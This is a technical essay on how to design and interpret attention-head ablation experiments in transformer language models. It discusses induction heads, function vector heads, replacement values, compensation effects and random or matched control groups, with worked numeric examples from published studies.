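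On the interventionist reading that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, a claim about setting X to some value is true only if every intervention that does so, within the relevant circumstances, has the stated result. Suppose Y equals 3 only when X is exactly 1.5. Then it is false that setting X anywhere between 1 and 3 makes Y equal 3, even if X is currently 1.5. Similarly, "losing CMR-likeness harms in-context learning" would be true only if every edit that raises the CMR distance harmed in-context learning, including edits that leave the attention pattern unchanged. A claim about particular attention weights avoids this problem. One such claim is that attention to the tokens at lags −1 and +2 to +5 lowers the loss on web text when the successor's weight stays the same.

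### Is there anything to a head besides its pattern and output?

A head consists only of an attention pattern and an output, so removing the head certainly removes its behaviour. But in Y(0,0), both b and o are 0.

The sceptic can go further, because a head's attention pattern and its output-value part have no effect without each other. The output-value part has nothing to write if every attention weight is zero, and the weights move no information if the output-value part is zero. If b and o equal 1 when the pattern and the output-value part are present and 0 when they are removed, then Y(0,1) and Y(1,0) must both equal Y(0,0). Any fall in Y after the whole head is ablated therefore shows that both parts are needed.

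This argument is valid, but it proves only that the head needs some attention pattern. The behaviours that researchers name are narrower. For a head attending to an earlier match, the sum that defines its output splits into three parts:

out(i) = contribution of the successor + contribution of the successor's neighbours + contribution of all other tokens

Ablation deletes all three, whereas contiguity beyond the successor concerns only the middle one. Softmax also never produces the extreme case of no attention at all, so a researcher needs to know whether the observed attention pattern helps more than a specified alternative.

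A head's attention pattern also changes with the text. Suppose a head that Ji-An and colleagues selected on shuffled words does not attend to neighbouring tokens on web pages, which are the texts that matter here. Then b is already 0 on those pages in the intact model, and the head's contribution there must come entirely from other properties.

### What the ablation establishes

A fall in performance shows that the head's output affects the chosen outcome on the chosen texts, compared with the chosen replacement. It also shows that the behaviour, the other properties or both are causally relevant, since otherwise all four values of Y would be equal. This is enough for some purposes, such as shrinking a model by deleting heads. An engineer doing that needs to know which heads can be removed with little effect on performance, and the reason matters less.

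Even for the head as a whole, the result may be weaker than the word "essential" suggests. If the model in the example gets 10% of the answers right without worked examples, in-context learning adds 80 percentage points to its accuracy. After the ablation it still gets 60% right, so removing the head takes away 30 of those points and leaves 50.

If performance doesn't fall when a head is removed, the result proves less than a fall would. Other heads may have compensated, or two effects within the head may have cancelled out. For example, if a behaviour adds 15 points and the head's other properties subtract 15, the score could be 80 both with the head intact (Y(1,1)) and with it removed (Y(0,0)). The head would then appear to do nothing, even though removing only the behaviour would lower the score to 65 (Y(0,1)) and removing only the other properties would raise it to 95 (Y(1,0)).

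A claim about the behaviour itself may be that it is necessary for the head's effect, that it is sufficient, or that it accounts for a share of the effect, and each claim needs different measurements. The behaviour is necessary if removing it alone loses all 30 points, which is tested by measuring Y(0,1), and sufficient if keeping it alone preserves all 30, which is tested by measuring Y(1,0). Its share is the part of the 30 points due to it, and the two measurements can give different values for that share.

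| What does the work | Necessary? | Sufficient? | Share lost when the behaviour alone goes | Share kept when the behaviour alone stays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The behaviour | Yes | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| The other properties | No | No | 0% | 0% |
| Both are needed | Yes | No | 100% | 0% |
| Either suffices | No | Yes | 0% | 100% |

Real results will usually fall in between. Suppose blocking the behaviour in an otherwise working head gives an estimate of 80 for Y(0,1), and removing everything except the behaviour gives an estimate of 75 for Y(1,0). Removing the behaviour then loses 10 of the 30 points, and keeping only the behaviour preserves 15. The behaviour's share is a third by the first measure and half by the second, and a careful paper would report both. Averaging them can mislead, because the average can be 50% whether the behaviour is useless on its own or fully sufficient.

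When researchers remove many heads together, as Ji-An and colleagues did, b and o describe the whole group. Attention to neighbours might account for the full contribution of three of the heads and none of the contribution of the other eleven, and the group's result would not show it. Heads can also be redundant. If two heads can each supply the same information through attention to neighbours, blocking that attention in one may change nothing, while blocking it in both lowers performance.

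## Choosing the outcome and the replacement for the removed head

The result of an ablation depends partly on what the researcher chooses to measure and what value they choose to pass to later layers in place of the head's output. Either choice can shrink a large effect or reverse its direction.

### When damage looks like an improvement

In 2022, Olsson and colleagues ran the ablations that did most to make induction heads the leading explanation of in-context learning. They removed heads one at a time from twelve small transformers at many points in training, for a total of more than 50,000 ablations. In the models without multilayer perceptrons, almost all of the in-context learning appeared to come from induction heads. For small models with perceptrons, they considered the evidence only suggestive. They did not ablate heads in their larger models because the computation needed grows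 faster than model size. They estimated that a model with ten times as many parameters needs about 21 times as much. The paper's causal evidence therefore comes from models with at most six layers.

In the same experiments, removing most of the other heads increased the measured amount of in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues explain that a model can predict some tokens from either general knowledge or the context. If an ablation damages the model's general knowledge, using the context can improve its predictions more.

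An intact model might give "Angeles" a 90% probability after "Los" anywhere in a text, so a longer context doesn't help. Suppose that removing a head cuts this probability to 10% at token 50, but only to 80% at token 500, because by then "Los Angeles" has already appeared and the model can copy it. The loss on "Angeles" is now 2.3 nats at token 50 and 0.2 nats at token 500. The token-loss difference has risen from 0 to 2.1 nats, although the model now predicts the word worse in both places.

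Averaged over many tokens, the results for different kinds of head might look like this:

| | Loss at token 50 | Loss at token 500 | Token-loss difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 3.0 | 2.6 | 0.4 |
| Without a head that uses distant context | 3.0 | 2.9 | 0.1 |
| Without a head that helps ordinary prediction | 3.5 | 2.9 | 0.6 |
| Without a head that does both | 3.5 | 3.1 | 0.4 |

The head in the last row matters a great deal, but removing it does not change the token-loss difference. Anyone who reports only this difference would miss the head's importance.

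This also complicates comparisons with random heads. If removing random heads raises the token-loss difference from 0.4 to 0.5, and removing the selected heads leaves it at 0.4, the two groups differ by 0.1 even though removing the selected heads had no effect on the difference. Studies such as that of Ji-An and colleagues therefore need to compare both groups with the intact model and report the two losses separately. Few-shot accuracy can also mislead, since it falls when a model loses knowledge that it needs with or without examples, and it does not always change together with the token-loss difference.

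### Outcomes that nearly restate the behaviour

Researchers can avoid the complications of web text by measuring performance on a task much closer to what the heads are known to do. Bajaj and colleagues gave models a list of 500 common words in random order, followed by a repeat of one word from the middle of the list. They recorded the probability each model assigned to the word that had followed it the first time. They tested base and instruction-tuned versions of four models with seven to nine billion parameters and averaged the results across 5,000 shuffled lists. They removed either the 100 heads with the highest induction scores or, for comparison, 100 random heads from outside the top 300.

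The base models gave the next word on the list these probabilities:

| Base model | Intact | Without 100 induction heads | Without 100 random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.10% | 0.09% | 0.93% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.06% | 0.01% | 0.09% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.17% | 0.03% | 0.27% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 7.1% | 0.21% | 0.48% |

Removing induction heads lowered the probability in all four models, but Llama's was already close to zero. Gemma's fell very far, but removing random heads caused most of the same drop. The contrast is clearer in the instruction-tuned Mistral, where the probability was 4.3% with one induction head removed, 1.4% with 100 removed, and 6.9% with 100 random heads removed.

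Removing random heads made the next word more likely in every model except base Gemma. Bajaj and colleagues suggest that some heads normally oppose or dilute the prediction of that word. Removing a control group of heads can therefore change the outcome by itself, as in the 2022 ablations.

The results for more than 100 random heads look less reliable. In all four base models, the published probabilities for 200 and 300 random heads are identical to five decimal places, which is unlikely if the ablations were run separately.

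This outcome is very close to the property used to select the heads. The induction score measures attention to the next word in a repeated list, and the outcome measures how likely the model is to predict that word. The fall in this probability suggests that the attention affects predictions. But it would be surprising if removing 100 such heads had no effect on this task, so the result provides little evidence about whether they help a model learn antonyms from examples.

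Bajaj and colleagues also used a few-shot task. Each prompt contained lists of 14 letters. An exact copy followed every list except the last, which the model had to copy itself. Mistral and Gemma did not learn the task reliably, which left only Llama and Qwen. The table gives the probability that, after recalling one letter, the model recalled the next letter on the list.

| Heads removed | 0 | 10 | 25 | 50 | 100 |
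|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned Qwen, induction heads | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.00 | 0.25 |
| Instruction-tuned Qwen, random heads | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Base Llama, induction heads | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.10 |
| Base Llama, random heads | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.46 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

With 50 heads removed, Qwen shows a very clear contrast between removing induction heads and removing random heads. With 100 removed, removing random heads does at least as much damage, so we can no longer attribute the damage to induction specifically. In base Llama, removing random heads already does slightly more damage at 25 heads. The standard deviations there are above 0.4, so a single column is weak evidence.

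The task is few-shot in form, but once the examples have made the format clear, the model only has to copy a list. In an antonym task, the right answer usually has not followed an earlier occurrence of the current word, so copying what came after that word would not produce it. The less an outcome resembles the behaviour, the more a positive result supports a claim about in-context learning in general. However, more of the head's other properties could then explain the result.

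An experiment can keep a broad outcome and still test a specific behaviour by checking where that behaviour should make predictions worse. Olsson and colleagues compared a model's predictions on the opening of *Harry Potter* before and after its induction heads formed. The model became better at completing "The Dursleys", which appears several times, but worse at predicting "Potter" the first time "Mrs Potter" appeared, because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs". If a group of heads works by successor matching, removing it should worsen the prediction of "The Dursleys" and improve that of "Potter". General disruption of the model would probably worsen both, but an average over all tokens would not reveal the difference.

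### What to put in the head's place

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, point out that replacing a component's output can do damage in two ways, which they call deletion and spoofing. The replacement deletes the information about the current text that the component would have passed to later layers. It can also spoof, or insert false information, either by representing the text as a different one or by putting later layers in a state that never occurred in training. A researcher who wants to know how much a head contributes is interested in deletion.

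For example, suppose a head writes 6 in some direction of the residual stream if the current token has occurred before and 4 if it has not, and each happens half of the time. Only the difference between 6 and 4 is informative, but the weights of later layers have adapted to receiving about 5.

| Replacement | Value that later layers receive | What it preserves | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
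| Zero | 0 | Nothing that the head writes | Later layers never received 0 in training and may fail at unrelated work |
| Mean | 5 | The constant part of the output | The average keeps whatever the averaged texts have in common |
| Resampled | 6 or 4, from a randomly chosen text | The usual range of values | The value is wrong for the current text half of the time |
| Optimised | The constant that does the least damage | The constant part and a best guess | The best guess may solve part of the task |

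Replacing the head's output with zero is the simplest choice and needs no reference texts. However, a perceptron that usually receives a value of about 5 from the head may stop working properly when it receives 0, even if the head had no meaningful role in the prediction. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) reports a consequence of this when cutting a model down to the components needed for one task. Maintaining good performance required keeping more components when the rest were set to zero than when they were replaced with their means.

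Li and Janson propose the optimised replacement, which they call optimal ablation. They search for a constant a* that keeps the ablated model's predictions as close as possible to those of the intact model:

a* = the value of a that minimises the average of L(M(x, a), M(x)) over the texts x

Here M(x) is the intact model's prediction, M(x, a) is the prediction with the head's output fixed at a, and L is the loss between them. No replacement chosen independently of the text can give a lower average loss than a*. Resampling, for example, draws a constant at random for each text. Each of those constants gives an average loss at least as high as a* does, so resampling does too. In practice, there is no formula for a*, so researchers start from the head's mean output and improve it by gradient descent, which finds a good constant but not necessarily the best one.

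Li and Janson tested this on the heads and perceptron layers of GPT-2 small, using a task of completing sentences about Mary and John. For the median component, the optimised constant did 33% as much damage as the mean, 18% as much as resampling and 11% as much as zero. Since a constant contains no information about the prompt, they attribute the excess damage from the other methods entirely to spoofing. By that reasoning, almost nine-tenths of the measured effect of zeroing a typical component in this task did not come from losing the information it carried.

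The ranking of components by importance also changed with the replacement. The rankings were compared with one from counterfactual ablation, which gives the component the output it would have had on a matching prompt with different names. The correlation with this ranking was 0.91 for optimised constants, 0.83 for both means and resampling, and 0.59 for zeros. Counterfactual ablation is an imperfect standard because the matching prompt shares most of its words with the original, so some useful information survives. It also requires pairs of matching prompts, which are hard to write for web text.

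In informal work on Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, two ablation methods gave different results about which head most affected a feature of the model's internal activity that responds when a word or phrase appears for the second time. Zeroing head 3 in layer 12 reduced the feature's activity by 57%, but replacing the head's output with its mean raised the activity by 7%. The largest change under mean replacement came from head 2, where it raised the activity by 14%, although zeroing that head had made almost no difference. Zeroing alone would have made head 3 look like the feature's main source, which is probably wrong. These results cover only one layer, and they measure a feature's activity rather than the quality of the model's predictions.

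In few-shot tasks, replacing a head's output with a mean or an optimised constant can hide what the head contributes. If a researcher ablates a function vector head during antonym prompts and replaces its output with its mean over antonym prompts, the replacement still encodes the antonym task, so the head appears not to matter. An optimised constant fitted to antonym prompts can have the same effect. Taking the mean over prompts from many tasks largely avoids this problem, because no single task dominates the average.

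Papers can also use the same term for different interventions. Bajaj and colleagues use "mean ablation" for setting all of a head's attention scores to their mean, rather than replacing the head's output with its average. The head then attends equally to every position and still outputs a blend of the text. This lowered the probability of the next word less than switching the heads off completely.

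### Effects through later heads

A head can affect a prediction directly, by raising or lowering logits, or indirectly, by changing what later components do. Olsson and colleagues separate out part of the indirect effect by setting the head's output to zero while keeping every attention pattern as it was in the intact model. Later heads then attend where they did before, but they no longer receive any information from the removed head.

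Removing a previous-token head makes induction fail if the model recomputes its attention patterns. If the patterns are instead frozen from the original run, the induction head still attends to the right position and copies the right token. The previous-token head then seems almost irrelevant, although the model could not have produced those patterns without it.

Suppose that removing a head lowers few-shot accuracy by 30 percentage points, but by only 5 when the attention patterns of later heads are frozen. Most of the head's effect then depends on where later heads attend, and an explanation based on what the head copies is probably wrong. If accuracy instead falls by 30 points with the patterns frozen and by only 10 without freezing, later heads must have changed their attention in a way that made up for part of the loss.

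Most of Olsson and colleagues' ablation results come from the frozen version, which is simple to interpret in a model without perceptrons. With the attention patterns fixed, the logits in such a model are, apart from a final rescaling, a sum of contributions from the heads and the current token, and the ablation subtracts every term that passes through the removed head. In a model with perceptrons, the contributions can't be separated this way, because the perceptrons' response to one head's output can depend on another head's output.

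Freezing the attention patterns still does not isolate the head's direct effect, because its output can pass through a perceptron or the values of a later head before it affects the logits. To measure the direct effect alone, a researcher converts the head's output straight into logits, skipping all later layers.

Saanum, Demircan and colleagues (2025), in *A Circuit for Predicting Hierarchical Structure In-Context in Large Language Models*, show that the damage to a later head can be subtle. They made sequences in which the same token is followed by different tokens in different contexts. A simple version uses three blocks, "a b c", "b c a" and "c b a", repeated in random order. After c comes a in the second block but b in the third, so the model has to work out which block it is in as well as find an earlier c and copy what followed.

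In three models from the Qwen2.5 family, induction heads in later layers learned during the prompt to attend to successors from the right kind of block, while induction heads in earlier layers attended to successors from any block. The same division appeared in ordinary sentences. After a text had mentioned San Antonio and San Francisco and then returned to the Alamo, a late head at the next "San" attended more to "Antonio" than to "Francisco", while an early head attended to both about equally.

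To find out where the late heads get the necessary information, Saanum and colleagues trained simple classifiers to predict from each head's output whether the current block was the same as the previous one. The classifiers were right more than 90% of the time for several heads, which the researchers call context-matching heads. One of these, head 4 in layer 13 of the 1.5-billion-parameter model, attends to the previous token, like the first head of an induction pair.

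They then removed this one head and watched an induction head in the next layer, which still attended mostly to successors but almost completely lost the ability to pick successors from the right kind of block. Removing all the context-matching heads sharply reduced the model's accuracy, and did much more harm than removing the same number of other heads.

A standard induction score might not have revealed the problem. It uses a list that repeats once, in which each token has only one successor, so there is no wrong context to choose. The later head could still get a high score after losing most of its usefulness. So when an ablation lowers in-context learning, induction scores that remain high elsewhere in the model don't show that the other induction heads are working normally.

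Saanum and colleagues argue that chains of such heads pass information forward from more distant tokens. Their experiment shows that the later head depends on the earlier one, but ablating a whole head does not show which part of its output matters.

### Compensation and effects that do not add up

Removing a head may have little effect because another head already performed the same function, or because a later component changes its behaviour and partly compensates for the loss. Researchers call this compensation self-repair, or the Hydra effect.

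Some compensation requires no backup mechanism. Before a transformer computes its logits, it rescales the residual stream to a standard size. Olsson and colleagues note that this can hide the importance of heads that do similar things. Suppose two heads each add 3 in the direction of the right answer, and the rest of the model adds 4 at right angles to it. Their sum has length √(6² + 4²), or about 7.2, and after rescaling to length 1, its component in the direction of the right answer is 0.83. Without one of the heads, the length before rescaling is √(3² + 4²), or 5, and the rescaled component is 0.60, while without both heads the component is 0.

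The two heads are identical, but removing the first worsens the outcome by 0.23 and then removing the second worsens it by another 0.60. If we tested each head separately and added the results, we would expect a joint effect of 0.46, but the true effect is 0.83. The joint effect is usually larger than the sum of the separate effects when heads back each other up. It is smaller than the sum when heads form a chain, such as a previous-token head and the induction head that depends on it, because removing either head breaks the chain and removing the other as well adds little.

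In *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning*, Doan, Hiraoka and Inui (2025) report that performance dropped abruptly as they removed induction heads from Llama-3.1-8B, which has 1,024 attention heads. The model saw ten labelled examples and had to decide whether a new sequence followed a pattern, such as the repetition in "X H X H". Removing the head with the highest induction score had minimal effect. Removing three or more of the highest-scoring heads reduced recall, the share of pattern examples that the model labelled correctly, by about 75 to 77 percentage points on three tasks with letters and by 53 to 63 points on two tasks with words.

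Three heads may not be enough, however. The paper gives nearly the same figures for removing the top 3% of heads, which would be 31 heads, and its conclusion contrasts removing 1% with removing 3%. The result supports the claim that a small group of heads can matter far more than its highest-scoring member, but it doesn't establish exactly how many heads are needed.

The size of the collapse also depends on which outcome is measured. With the top 3% of heads removed, recall on the pattern examples fell, but recall on the examples without a pattern rose by 3 to 38 points, so the ablated model was partly just giving the "no pattern" label more often. Each task had equal numbers of both kinds of example, so overall accuracy is the average of the two recalls. It fell by 19 to 31 points, which is still serious but much less than 75. Doan and colleagues also saw broken outputs after removing heads,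 so some of the errors may be failures to answer properly rather than failures to recognise patterns.

The results from Qwen2.5-7B were more gradual, so performance does not collapse suddenly in every language model. Even in Llama, the curve alone does not show whether the heads back each other up or the damage accumulates until the model breaks. Removing the same heads in different orders would help. If any one of three heads can do the job, performance should collapse only when the last of them is removed, whichever that is. It should instead collapse whenever one particular head is removed if the model relies mostly on that head.

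When an outcome cannot fall below a minimum, two ablations can seem to interact even if their effects are independent. In the same paper, Doan and colleagues also switched off 250 neurons (single units of the perceptrons) that become more active when a text repeats itself. This lowered recall on the pattern examples by roughly 40 to 70 points, removing the induction heads lowered it by 50 to 77, and doing both lowered it by more than 90 points in three of the five tasks. They infer that the heads detect repetition and then activate the neurons. But recall cannot fall below zero, so separate losses of 60 and 70 points could not add up to 130, even if the heads and neurons worked independently. Differences in logits do not have this limit, so they are a better basis for claims about interaction.

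### Checks to run

Most of these problems leave traces that a researcher can look for with a few additional runs.

| Check | Warning sign | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Report the losses at tokens 50 and 500 separately | The difference changes mainly because of token 50 | The head helps ordinary prediction |
| Score each possible answer separately and count unusable outputs | Recall falls for one answer and rises for another | The model's preferred answer has shifted |
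| Add a task that copying cannot solve | The effect appears only on repeated lists | The head matters for copying, not for in-context learning generally |
| Repeat the ablation with zero, mean and resampled values | Different heads come out on top | The replacement is causing some of the damage |
| Take the mean over one task, then over many | The effect appears only with many tasks | The head supplies a summary of the task |
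| Repeat the ablation with later attention patterns frozen | The effect almost disappears | The head works by directing later heads |
| Measure where later heads attend after the ablation | They attend to successors from the wrong context | The removed head helped them choose between matches |
| Remove heads singly, in pairs and in growing groups | Single heads do little but the group does a lot | Other heads compensate |
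| Remove equally many random heads at every step | Performance collapses here too | The groups are too large to say anything specific |

Three outcomes and four replacements produce twelve results for the same group of heads. A researcher who chooses among the results after seeing them can probably find one in which the heads look essential. It is safer to name the main outcome and replacement before running the ablation, and to publish all twelve results.

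## Choosing the heads to compare

Researchers can learn little from the damage caused by removing a group of heads unless they know how much damage removing a different group would cause. The choice of comparison group also determines which rival explanations the experiment can rule out.

| Comparison | Explanation it can rule out | Explanation it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Random heads from the whole model | Removing any heads does this much damage | The selected heads are in more important layers |
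| Random heads from the same layers | The layers account for the damage | The selected heads are useful for many purposes |
| Heads with similar output size or general importance | Any heavily used head does this much damage | The selected heads have some other specific property |
| Heads matched on a rival property, or selected heads that lack it | The rival property accounts for the damage | A rival that nobody has measured |

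### Random heads

Random groups differ from each other, so one is not enough. A researcher removes many of them and counts how many do at least as much damage as the selected heads. If k of B random groups do, the p-value is:

p = (k + 1) / (B + 1)

Even if no random group comes close, p cannot be smaller than 1/(B + 1).

| Random groups | 3 | 5 | 20 | 24 | 250 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
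| Smallest possible p | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.048 | 0.040 | 0.004 | 0.001 |

In *Reading Without a Reader*, Saldaña Ulloa (2026) removed the strongest induction head from each of eight small models and compared the loss of copying ability with the loss from removing 24 other randomly chosen heads, one at a time. The induction head stood out in three models, where removing it caused losses 2.1, 4.3 and 9.6 standard deviations above the average for the random heads. All three results have a p-value of 0.04, the smallest possible with 24 random heads. Testing eight models also makes a false positive more likely. The simplest correction divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by eight, giving 0.00625, which a test can reach only with at least 159 random heads.

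Reporting the result in standard deviations doesn't solve the problem. A result 9.6 standard deviations from the mean would be almost impossible by chance if damage followed a bell curve, but a few components do far more damage than the rest, a pattern Saldaña Ulloa found in other ablations in the same paper.

Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, compared the heads with the largest effect on a task with 1,000 random groups of heads. Each prompt gave GPT-2 small four words followed by the first three again, so the right next word was the fourth. Huang zeroed each of the 144 heads in turn on 100 prompts, picked the five whose removal most lowered the log-probability of the right word, and measured their effect on 100 new prompts. The new prompts matter because heads that rank highest on one set do so partly by luck. On the new set, removing one of the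 five lowered the log-probability by 0.412 nats on average, compared with 0.029 for random heads. None of the 1,000 random groups had as large an effect (p = 0.001).

Yet at least three of these five heads cannot be induction heads, because they are in the first layer, where no earlier head can supply information about which token came before a match. They may produce something that later heads need, or setting their output to zero may simply disrupt the model. Huang does not claim that they perform induction. A very small p-value on a copying task shows that the heads are unusual, which they could be without copying.

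The 1,000 groups required no extra runs because Huang averaged effects already measured for single heads. This is enough to support a claim about the average head in a group, but a claim about removing five heads together requires ablating them jointly, because heads can compensate for each other or depend on each other.

Huang also found an error in existing ablation code that would make any comparison meaningless. GPT-2 small joins the 64 numbers from each of its 12 heads into a list of 768, then multiplies the list by a matrix to get the update to the residual stream. A correct ablation sets the head's 64 numbers to zero before this multiplication. The code set 64 numbers to zero afterwards, when each number was already a mix of contributions from all 12 heads. The effects measured by the two methods had a correlation of only 0.057, and the methods had none of their top five heads in common.

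### Heads from the same layers

Heads with a given behaviour tend to cluster in certain layers, and some layers matter more than others, so a layer-matched control replaces each selected head with a random head from the same layer. Ablating Huang's five heads also had a larger effect than ablating the matched groups, at 0.412 nats against an average of 0.051 (p = 0.001).

*The Communication Map of a Transformer* (Wang, 2026) applies layer matching to a larger group. The study uses only the model's weights to measure how closely the directions one component writes to in the residual stream align with the directions a later component reads from. In GPT-2 small, a clustering algorithm divided the well-connected heads into five communities. One community had 30 heads, including the model's five strongest induction heads.

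To test this community, Wang gave the model 128 random tokens followed by an exact copy. The induction gain is the average loss on the first block minus the average loss on the copy, and it was 12.4 nats in the intact model. He replaced the outputs of various groups of heads with their averages and compared each group with five random groups with the same number of heads in each layer.

| Heads removed | Number | Share of induction gain lost | Median of random groups | Worst random group |
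|---|---|---|---|---|
| The five induction heads | 5 | 60.8% | 0.5% | 1.4% |
| A previous-token head | 1 | 1.9% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| The other 24 heads in the community | 24 | 13.5% | 5.6% | 36.1% |
| The community without its induction heads | 25 | 72.9% | 2.8% | 3.5% |
| The whole community | 30 | 94.7% | 1.9% | 4.9% |

Removing the whole community stopped almost all of the copying, while removing matched random groups had almost no effect. With only five random groups, p could not be below 0.17, but the gap between 94.7% and 4.9% is so wide that this hardly matters. Predictions on the first block did not get worse, so the gain fell because copying stopped. The ablation also raised the loss on ordinary text by 0.51 nats, so these heads matter there too.

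The five known induction heads account for much less than the full community of 30 heads does. Removing the other 25 heads and keeping those five does even more damage than removing the five. Removing the previous-token head alone causes a 1.9% drop and removing the remaining 24 heads causes a 13.5% drop, but removing all 25 causes a 72.9% drop, so each group seems to compensate when the other is removed. A researcher who removed only the heads with the highest induction scores would therefore underestimate how many heads support induction.

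Five random groups are too few for the 24 remaining heads. Ablating one of them removed 36.1% of the gain, far more than the 13.5% removed by ablating the selected heads. That random group may have included some of the five induction heads, which were not among the selected heads. With only the other four random groups, the result would have looked much stronger.

Layer matching does not work well when the selected heads fill most of a layer. In Pythia-2.8B, the community contains 443 of the model's 1,024 heads, including more than half of the heads in 17 layers. Wang could fill the matched groups only by including 222 of the community's own heads. Removing such a group destroyed 90.5% of the induction gain, close to the 97.1% destroyed by removing the community. Removing random groups of the same size from outside the community destroyed only 2.9%, but those heads came from different layers.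 In GPT-Neo-125M, the overlap was only two heads out of 32, yet removing the matched groups destroyed 97.1% of the gain. This model is therefore fragile in general, and Wang does not count its result as evidence.

*Thought Anchors* (2025) faced the same shortage when removing up to 512 heads that concentrate their attention on particular parts of a text. Where a layer had too few unselected heads, the study used the layer's heads with the least concentrated attention as controls. If the selected group takes 60% of a layer, and the control group is the same size, at least 20% of the layer's heads must be in both groups. This overlap makes removing the control heads look more harmful and the selected heads look less special, so a researcher should report it or select fewer heads.

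Saldaña Ulloa also compared the strongest induction head with the perceptron in the same layer. In Pythia-70M, removing the head lowered the copying score by 1.41, while removing the perceptron lowered it by 2.16. The induction head stood out among heads in some models, but this does not mean that attention contributes more to copying than the rest of the layer.

### Heads of similar size or general importance

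Heads in the same layer can still differ in how much they write into the residual stream. *Borrowed Geometry* (2026) compared one head in Google's Gemma 4 31B with heads matched to it on several measures of size. Removing that head did 2.8 times as much damage as removing heads with activations of similar size, but only 1.2 times as much as removing heads with output matrices of similar size. The size of its output matrix may therefore explain most of the extra damage in the first comparison. Among the 32 heads in its layer, those that scored higher on copying text tended to do less damage when removed. Selecting heads by copying score had found an important part of the model, but it did not identify the important heads within that layer.

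A researcher can also check whether heads matter generally by running the same ablation on an unrelated task, as Huang did with simple addition. Removing one of the five selected heads worsened performance by 0.412 nats on the copying task and about 0.27 nats on addition, a difference of 0.139. Random groups showed a difference that large often enough to give a p-value of 0.078. In a larger run planned in advance, the difference shrank to 0.056 and p rose to 0.274. Removing the same five heads had affected copying more than removing either random or layer-matched groups, at p = 0.001, so much of their effect may be general disruption. In DistilGPT2, a smaller relative of GPT-2, the selected heads did pass the addition test.

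Huang used the log-probability of the right answer for both tasks because accuracy might not have shown the damage from ablation. GPT-2 small got none of the addition problems right even when intact, so its accuracy could not fall. It got 99.5% of the copying prompts right, so its accuracy could have stayed high even if it had become much less confident in the right answers.

Researchers can match heads on too much. Suppose they match heads on how much removing each one raises the loss at token 500 of a web page. If the selected heads matter because they use distant context, the matched heads will have equally large effects on late tokens, and the comparison will find little difference whether or not the selected behaviour causes in-context learning. Matching on the increase in loss at token 50 is safer, because much less of the loss there depends on distant context.

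### Matching and exclusion

To test a rival explanation, researchers have to measure the rival property in every head. They can then look for control heads that have it but lack the property under study. *Seen but Unsaid* (2026) did this in models that answer questions about pairs of images. It had selected heads by how well they linked corresponding parts of the two images. The rival explanation was that these heads simply pay a lot of attention from one image to the other. The study excluded heads with high correspondence scores, then matched each selected head with the head, not already used, that had the most similar total attention between the images. It then trained the heads instead of removing them. In one of four comparisons, the matched heads closed about 40% of the gap between random heads and the selected ones. In the other three, they did about as well as random heads. The amount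 of attention therefore explains at most part of the selected heads' advantage.

A more closely matched control group isn't always harder to beat. *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* (2026) compared selected groups of 100 heads with 20 random groups from the same layers, and with 20 more that also matched them on attention to the image. One selected group beat every group matched on attention but not every group matched only on layers. With 20 random groups, a single one can change the result, and the study later raised the number of layer-matched groups to 250 for two of the selected groups.

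An exclusion control changes the selected heads instead of the comparison heads. The researcher sets aside the selected heads that also score high on the rival property and ablates only the rest. This is most informative when done in both directions. Suppose a model has some heads that do only induction, some that carry only function vectors, and some that do both. The table shows which ablations should damage few-shot learning if no other heads compensate.

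| What few-shot learning needs | Remove induction heads | Remove function vector heads | Remove induction heads, sparing function vector heads | Remove function vector heads, sparing induction heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function vectors | Damage | Damage | No damage | Damage |
| Induction | Damage | Damage | Damage | No damage |
| Both in the same head | Damage | Damage | No damage | No damage |

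The first two columns are identical in every row, so only the ablations with exclusion can distinguish the three cases.

### Induction heads against function vector heads

Yin and Steinhardt ran this comparison in 12 models: seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, four sizes of GPT-2, and Llama 2 with seven billion parameters. They scored function vector heads with Todd and colleagues' method, in which a head's average output on correct prompts for a task replaces its output on prompts with shuffled answers:

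function vector score = P(right answer with the replacement) − P(right answer without it)

If the model gives "small" a 5% probability as the opposite of "big" on a shuffled prompt, and 12% after the replacement, the head scores 0.07 on that prompt. The ablation experiments used 26 tasks to score the heads and 19 others to measure the damage, so a head could not look important merely because it had been selected on the same task.

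Induction heads and function vector heads are mostly distinct. In seven models, no head was in the top 2% on both scores, and in the other five the overlap was 5% to 15%. Function vector heads also tend to be in slightly deeper layers. But the scores are correlated. In most models, the top function vector heads were at around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and the top induction heads ranked similarly high for function vectors.

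This correlation matters once an experiment removes many heads. In a model with 1,024 heads, a function vector head at the 92nd percentile of induction scores ranks about 80th. Removing the top 2% of induction heads (20 heads) leaves it in place, but removing the top 10% (about 100 heads) removes it too.

Yin and Steinhardt removed between 1% and 20% of heads, replacing each head's output with its average over their task prompts. Removing function vector heads reduced few-shot accuracy more than removing induction heads did, especially in larger models, when heads that belonged to both groups were not excluded. Removing induction heads still reduced accuracy more than removing random heads did. As they removed more heads, the accuracy curves for function vector and induction heads converged, as one would expect if the two groups increasingly overlapped.

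They then repeated the ablations for each type of head, sparing any heads in the top 2% on the other type's score. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads did about as much damage as removing random heads, while removing function vector heads still did severe damage. This is the pattern in the first row of the table above, and it suggests that earlier studies had attributed to induction an effect that came from heads with both properties. In the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, removing either type had a similar effect on few-shot accuracy. The main results held when they replaced the removed heads' outputs with zero or with the output of another randomly chosen head.

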